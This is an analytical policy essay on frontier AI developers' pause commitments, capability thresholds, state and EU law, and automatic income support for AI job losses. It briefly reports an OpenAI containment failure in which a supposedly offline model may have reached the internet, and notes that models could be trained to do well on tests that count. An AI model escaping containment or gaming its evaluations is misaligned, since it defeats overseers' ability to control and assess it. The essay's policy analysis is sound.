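Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current policy on December 2. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic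 must at least match those safeguards. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. This can happen if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, probably because AI is doing much of the work. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. If improvements in computing power and methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

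The company was close to this threshold throughout the fall of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July 15 had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had not seen the private data, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had been crossed by November.

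On October 26, in a filing for investors ahead of its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

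Using forecasts is sensible when data arrive late, since officials who wait for complete figures on a recession also act too late. But outsiders cannot check this forecast. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of the models' goals, and better internal attacks on Anthropic's safeguards. The company had already finished one such project on October 6, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. An outside expert must also review Anthropic's risk reports if the company redacts them heavily, but none of these measures requires a delay.

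On November 30, nine months after Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay in training too. Anthropic was using its discretion to do part of what the promise had called for. Amodei called such steps voluntary and unilateral, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he still rejected a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

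### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Time inconsistency, rivalry and learning could each explain the reversal. One test is whether Anthropic would have been better off in 2023 if it could have made its promise unbreakable.

If the problem was time inconsistency, an unbreakable promise would have held the company to its own best plan. In that case, the company wanted safeguards in place before dangerous models arrived, foresaw that a pause would hurt it, and changed its mind when that harm was close.

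If the problem is rivalry, a developer would not gain by binding itself alone. Suppose two developers each get 6 if both wait for safeguards and 2 if both rush. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so a developer that bound itself alone would get 0 instead of 2. It would want a rule that covers both.

Anthropic's own account is mainly that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to agree. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, and both fit this account because waiting would not let a less careful rival get ahead. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits for the whole industry.

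Rivalry only partly explains why Anthropic dropped the promise. The old policy already had an escape clause for it, and Anthropic said in February that no rival had yet forced the choice. The company could have kept the promise and used the clause if necessary. Williams and Freund reply that this would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. That temptation is a reason to drop the promise, but it is also a reason to make the clause harder to use, perhaps by requiring an outsider's consent.

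Learning explains why Anthropic moved from fixed lists of safeguards to general arguments, because the company found the lists too rigid. It is a weaker explanation for dropping the pause. If tests turn out to be ambiguous, a cautious company would normally act earlier, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic also says it recognized from the start that one company might be unable to build the later safeguards and hoped governments would help, so what it learned was that they had not helped.

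The timing of these changes is consistent with time inconsistency. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one. In July, it changed the higher threshold, a week before the date on which METR thinks models may have crossed it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its February model, so it did not use the change to avoid all scrutiny. Companies also have good reason to clarify a definition when they need to apply it.

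Rivalry is probably the main reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and time inconsistency helps explain why it kept adjusting the thresholds. The release pause of November 2026 complicates this explanation, because Anthropic slowed down without an agreement. It may have had a large enough lead to do so, or a unilateral pause may never have been as harmful as it had argued.

Better evidence could distinguish between the explanations. Internal forecasts from 2023 would show what Anthropic expected to lose from a pause. If a law bound every American developer and Anthropic then sought exemptions from it, rivalry would look like an excuse. Its lobbying already provides some evidence, but it is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so many state laws that it was "not clearly superior to passing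 nothing".

### How other developers wrote theirs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 had the simplest rule. As Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that scored above "high". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

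Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, defined critical capability levels but left the company to choose the safeguards for each case. The company would pause work or add other protections if a model reached the warning levels before safeguards were ready. Under a February 2025 version, Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

When several companies each keep their safeguards only as long as the others do, they may all keep them or all drop them. A mistaken belief about a rival's secret project could lead companies that had all kept their safeguards to drop them.

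In August 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can check these figures, so they work much more like the 7% fall in an index that triggers a trading halt. But a model could meet both limits and still be dangerous. Nobody has yet found a clear measure of the danger itself, so developers must choose between a vague measure of it and a clear measure of something loosely related to it.

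### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic and the safeguards it would apply.

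New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this prohibition with duties similar to California's.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do and decide which risks they will accept. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

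| | Who sets the threshold? | Must the company ever stop? | Can it change the threshold? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The company | Only if its own framework says so | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
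| EU Code | The company | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable | Yes, with an explanation to regulators | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |

None of the three contains a capability threshold written by a legislature. The American laws make it illegal for a company to ignore its published framework, but they let the company rewrite the framework first. This arrangement gives the public time to object and deters quiet violations, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's February revision. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a court would not necessarily treat every promise in its better-known policy as binding.

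Among these rules, the EU Code comes closest to a mandatory pause, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. A company still applies its own definition of acceptable risk, but it has to justify that definition to a regulator that can demand information and impose a large fine. This makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient definition. The regulator's role is also the closest equivalent in these rules to that of bank examiners, who check a bank's own figures.

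### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 and again in September. Both pauses appear to have been discretionary, because no threshold in the company's April 2025 framework seems to have required them. Those thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help make a weapon or speed up AI research. The September pause followed a containment failure, which models at many levels of ability might cause.

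They weaken the claim that stopping is never a viable option for a leading company. They also suggest that incidents make better triggers than capabilities in one respect. People at OpenAI could argue for months about whether a model had crossed a research threshold, but a supposedly offline model either reached the internet or did not. But an incident trigger fires only after something has gone wrong.

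### Could a measure of progress serve as a trigger?

Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. Regulators would need an indicator to enforce the limits. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and developers and models are already covered by existing laws based on it.

But models also improve because developers find better methods, and a limit on computing power would not restrain that progress. In the illustration from Anthropic's policy, the ninefold yearly gain comes from three times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient. At those rates, models would still advance threefold in a year if regulators froze computing power.

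Capability itself is a more direct indicator. METR used one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Regulators could track how fast the best score rises and require a slowdown if that pace more than doubled.

METR's results show how hard it would be to enforce such a limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same, the estimate would have to exceed about 3.1 for regulators to be confident that the true figure was above 2, and fall below about 1.3 for them to be confident that it was not. Between those figures, a company could dispute the finding. Developers could also hold back a strong model from testing, or train models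 to do well on the tests that count.

A measure this uncertain is better suited to guided discretion than to an automatic halt. For example, an estimate above 1.5 could require an outside review, and one above 2 could require a delay unless an independent body agreed to lift it. The company would then have to persuade someone else that continuing was safe, instead of deciding for itself that the threshold was unclear. Regulators would also need the data that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). OpenAI argued in June that such decisions "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

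## Automatic income support for AI job losses

A law that automatically supports people who lose work to AI needs a reliable measure of lost work, whereas a law that automatically slowed AI development would need a reliable measure of AI progress. Blake (2026) notes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment. Legislators could therefore still settle the terms before anyone knows who will need the money.

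### Four proposals with few numbers

In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposed cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay.

The same month, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and congressional candidate who co-wrote the RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend". Payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to his team's memo, quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

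Third Way, a center-left think tank, published Horwitz and Moller's (2026) *AI Disruption Plan* in May. Anthropic (2026) followed in June with a three-tier framework for the United States.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Payment | Switch-off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (summary) | "AI-driven disruption" | Blank | Cash, training, wage insurance; amounts blank | Blank | Blank |
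| AI Dividend | Labor force participation, wages in affected sectors, or AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth | Blank | Direct payments; amount blank | Blank | Automatic, but no agency named |
| Third Way | Layoffs | A "spike" | A national minimum benefit, paid for longer in a disruption; amounts blank | Blank | Automatic, but no agency named |
| Anthropic | Mainly the unemployment rate | About 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | Longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance, monthly payments for basic needs; amounts blank | Temporary support ends as the labor market recovers | Policymakers, at each tier |

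OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which is fair for a first draft. But if legislators wait until jobs disappear to set the trigger's threshold, they will have to agree on it during the crisis, and the trigger will save them little time.

In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores promises that his program would respond to "real-world conditions, not political discretion". But somebody would still have to decide which sectors count as affected and how much productivity growth came from AI. Labor force participation also falls when the population ages, so a drop could start the payments even if AI hadn't caused it. Such false alarms are more likely because any one of his three conditions would be enough.

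Part of his funding would adjust automatically. The government would hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price well above today's. If a share trades at $100 today and the warrant's fixed price is $500, the warrant pays nothing unless the share rises above $500. If the share reaches $800, the warrant earns $300. The government would therefore receive money only if AI companies became far more valuable, which could happen without mass unemployment.

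Anthropic gives the most detail and calls unemployment the "primary trigger", but its tiers are a loose form of guided discretion rather than automatic. Policymakers would also watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, then judge whether they needed the next tier's measures. The only automatic response Anthropic proposes is longer unemployment insurance, and it says only that the country "should consider" this. The top tier's threshold is unclear because US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in 2020 but at about 25% in the 1930s.

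At the second tier, Anthropic would also support rules that make companies replace workers more slowly, if every company had to follow them. It cites competition as the reason, as it does when arguing against pausing AI development on its own.

### Bills with a trigger and bills that collect data

Some members of Congress have proposed a specific threshold. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, twice the usual limit, when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake.

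The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August, ties a tax to unemployment. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they process (the small units of text that models read and write) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Unemployment above 5% would trigger higher rates, which would rise as unemployment climbed. The bill provides no cash benefit; the money would instead create jobs in fields such as housing and child care, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes.

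In February, Senator Brian Schatz was planning a third bill. If unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, it would require regulators and grant programs to prioritize employment, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). It would not pay anyone directly either. All three lawmakers presented their bills as responses to AI, but none of the triggers requires showing that AI caused the unemployment.

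Most of the other bills pay for training or gather information. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* identified these as the two main priorities of the six bills it counted on the subject in the year to March 2026. One of the six, by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). These bills would not trigger income support, although a future trigger might use their data.

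### Jobs that companies never fill

Unemployment and layoffs may barely move if companies keep their staff but stop hiring young people. There are signs of this in the United States. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two employment groups, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* reports that they traced the gap to people companies never hired and considered AI a possible cause. *No Widespread Displacement...*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

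National unemployment was still only 4.0% in November. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, reports in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that about 211,000 people a week were filing new claims for unemployment benefits in 2026, roughly as many as just before the pandemic.

The evidence that AI is responsible is mixed. Head Topics reported that month, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, that Statistics Canada had found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak market for all young workers would explain that pattern better than AI. The Burning Glass estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. The Stanford evidence is stronger because it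 compares young workers exposed to AI with their peers, but exposed industries may have had other troubles.

A hypothetical labor market shows how much the choice of indicator matters. In it, 96 million people are employed and 4 million are looking for work. Of the 10 million people aged 22 to 25, 7.5 million are employed. The first trigger, which Schatz planned, fires when unemployment is above 5.5% for two quarters. The second fires when the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who are employed is at least 5 percentage points lower than two years earlier.

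| What happens over two years | Unemployment | Share of 22- to 25-year-olds in work | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies dismiss nobody but hire 1 million fewer young people; 400,000 of them keep looking and 600,000 do not | 4.4% | 65% | Silent | Fires |
| A recession costs 2.5 million people their jobs, 300,000 of them aged 22 to 25, and all keep looking | 6.5% | 72% | Fires | Silent |
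| 600,000 more young people choose to study instead of working | 4.0% | 69% | Silent | Fires (false alarm) |

A broader unemployment measure would not set off the first trigger either. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, Casar's tax follows a rate that includes discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. If half of the 600,000 people in the first row were discouraged, that rate would be about 4.7%, still too low to raise the tax.

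Even a trigger that detected the problem could set off the wrong response. Extra weeks of unemployment insurance do not help a graduate who has never had a job and so never qualified. Of the four proposals, Anthropic's addresses this most directly, through monthly payments to new entrants who can document a long, unsuccessful job search.

### Which job losses did AI cause?

Suppose a call center with 100 employees installs an AI system and loses its largest client in the same month. Either event alone would have led it to cut 25 jobs, but together they lead it to cut 40. The AI system accounts for 15 of those cuts if we count the lost client first, and 25 if we count the AI system first. Both answers are valid, so a benefit limited to workers who lose their jobs to AI would need a rule for choosing between them.

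The United States has tried tying benefits to the cause of a job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, created in 1962, gave training, longer benefits and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance to people who lost jobs because of international trade. Its authorization has lapsed, and nobody laid off after June 2022 can join. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, say tracing a job loss to AI could be especially hard because AI affects the whole economy at once. They also ask whether it is fair to help someone displaced by AI but not a neighbor displaced by another technology.

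Company reports would not establish whether AI caused layoffs. A company that faced a tax on AI layoffs would blame weak sales, while one that wanted to impress investors might credit AI for ordinary cuts. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

A trigger that applies whatever the cause of job loss avoids these disputes. Unemployment insurance already works this way, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Such a trigger would also fire in an ordinary recession, but people need help then too. The drawback is cost, especially for wage insurance, which could go to people who would have changed jobs anyway. Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to people affected by mass layoffs, a shrinking occupation or a large loss of earnings, none of which requires proof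 that AI was responsible.

### If unemployment never comes back down

The cause of job losses still matters in one way, because it affects how long the disruption lasts. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that Congress did not design unemployment insurance to support the economy through a lasting change in the kinds of work available.

If unemployment rose from 4% to 9% and stayed there, a trigger set at 8.5% would never switch off, while one that compares unemployment with earlier years, as Extended Benefits does, would switch off after about two years. The payment formula that Dynan and Elmendorf tested on past recessions would send households 5% of national output every year, or about $1.5 trillion at 2025 prices, with no end date.

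Even if the program stayed on, a 52-week limit would leave the people out of work longest, such as those whose occupations have disappeared, without benefits after a year. Extending benefits can also delay the move to a new line of work. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out.

Anthropic accepts that temporary and lasting shocks need different responses, and warns that some early measures could do harm in a lasting shock by tying income more closely to employment. It offers no test for telling the two apart, and there may not be one in the first year. Legislators could make the first two years of support automatic and require a vote on what should replace it, with payments continuing until they voted. They would still have discretion over the hardest decision, but support would not lapse suddenly as it did after earlier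 deadlocks in Congress.

### What four scenarios do to the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues estimated how AI would affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They started from official projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of national output in 2026 to 175%, and added faster productivity growth in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on work | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
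|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs are lost and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

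Debt is lower than projected in every scenario, but much of the improvement may not materialize. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, though Congress has historically let many programs keep pace with economic growth. The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the second but ends with the same debt, because the tax system takes an assumed 15% of the extra capital income, compared with about 26% of the mixed income in the second. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains, debt would fall to about 81%.

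These figures exclude the cost of new support. A universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

The fourth scenario also shows that the proposed triggers can miss job losses when workers leave the labor force. In that scenario, 6% of workers permanently lose their jobs, but most of them leave the labor force, so if unemployment started at 4%, it would end at only about 6%. Schatz's trigger would eventually fire, but unemployment would never reach the 8.5% in Wyden's bill or Anthropic's second tier.

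Dynan and colleagues mention a trigger that would fit this case better. The government would begin buying company shares for the public if capital's share of national income passed a preset level. They argue strongly against waiting for proof, because the owners of capital may by then have enough political power to block a response. Those owners might also be able to get a trigger repealed before it fired. Modest share purchases begun now would be harder to undo, since the economists expect a government to face larger political and legal obstacles in giving up shares than in cutting a tax.

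### Repairing unemployment insurance first

Other groups would start with the existing unemployment insurance program. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* argues for sweeping reforms to it before AI causes widespread job losses. According to NELP, bipartisan commissions had recommended these reforms as far back as 1980, but by the time new claims jumped to 6.6 million a week in March 2020, it was too late to make them.

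Dynan and colleagues agree that expanding an existing program is easier than creating a new one. But they note that unemployment insurance excludes some workers and stops when someone takes a lower-paid job. Wage insurance would support people who take such jobs. Under the old trade program's terms, a worker whose pay fell from $950 a week to $650 would receive half the difference, $150 a week, for up to two years. They cite a study in which eligibility for wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

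The order of the repairs matters because an automatic extension of unemployment insurance adds nothing for people outside the program. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that the present rules will exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect. Anthropic adds that many states still run old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. In those states, the money could arrive late even if a trigger fired on time.
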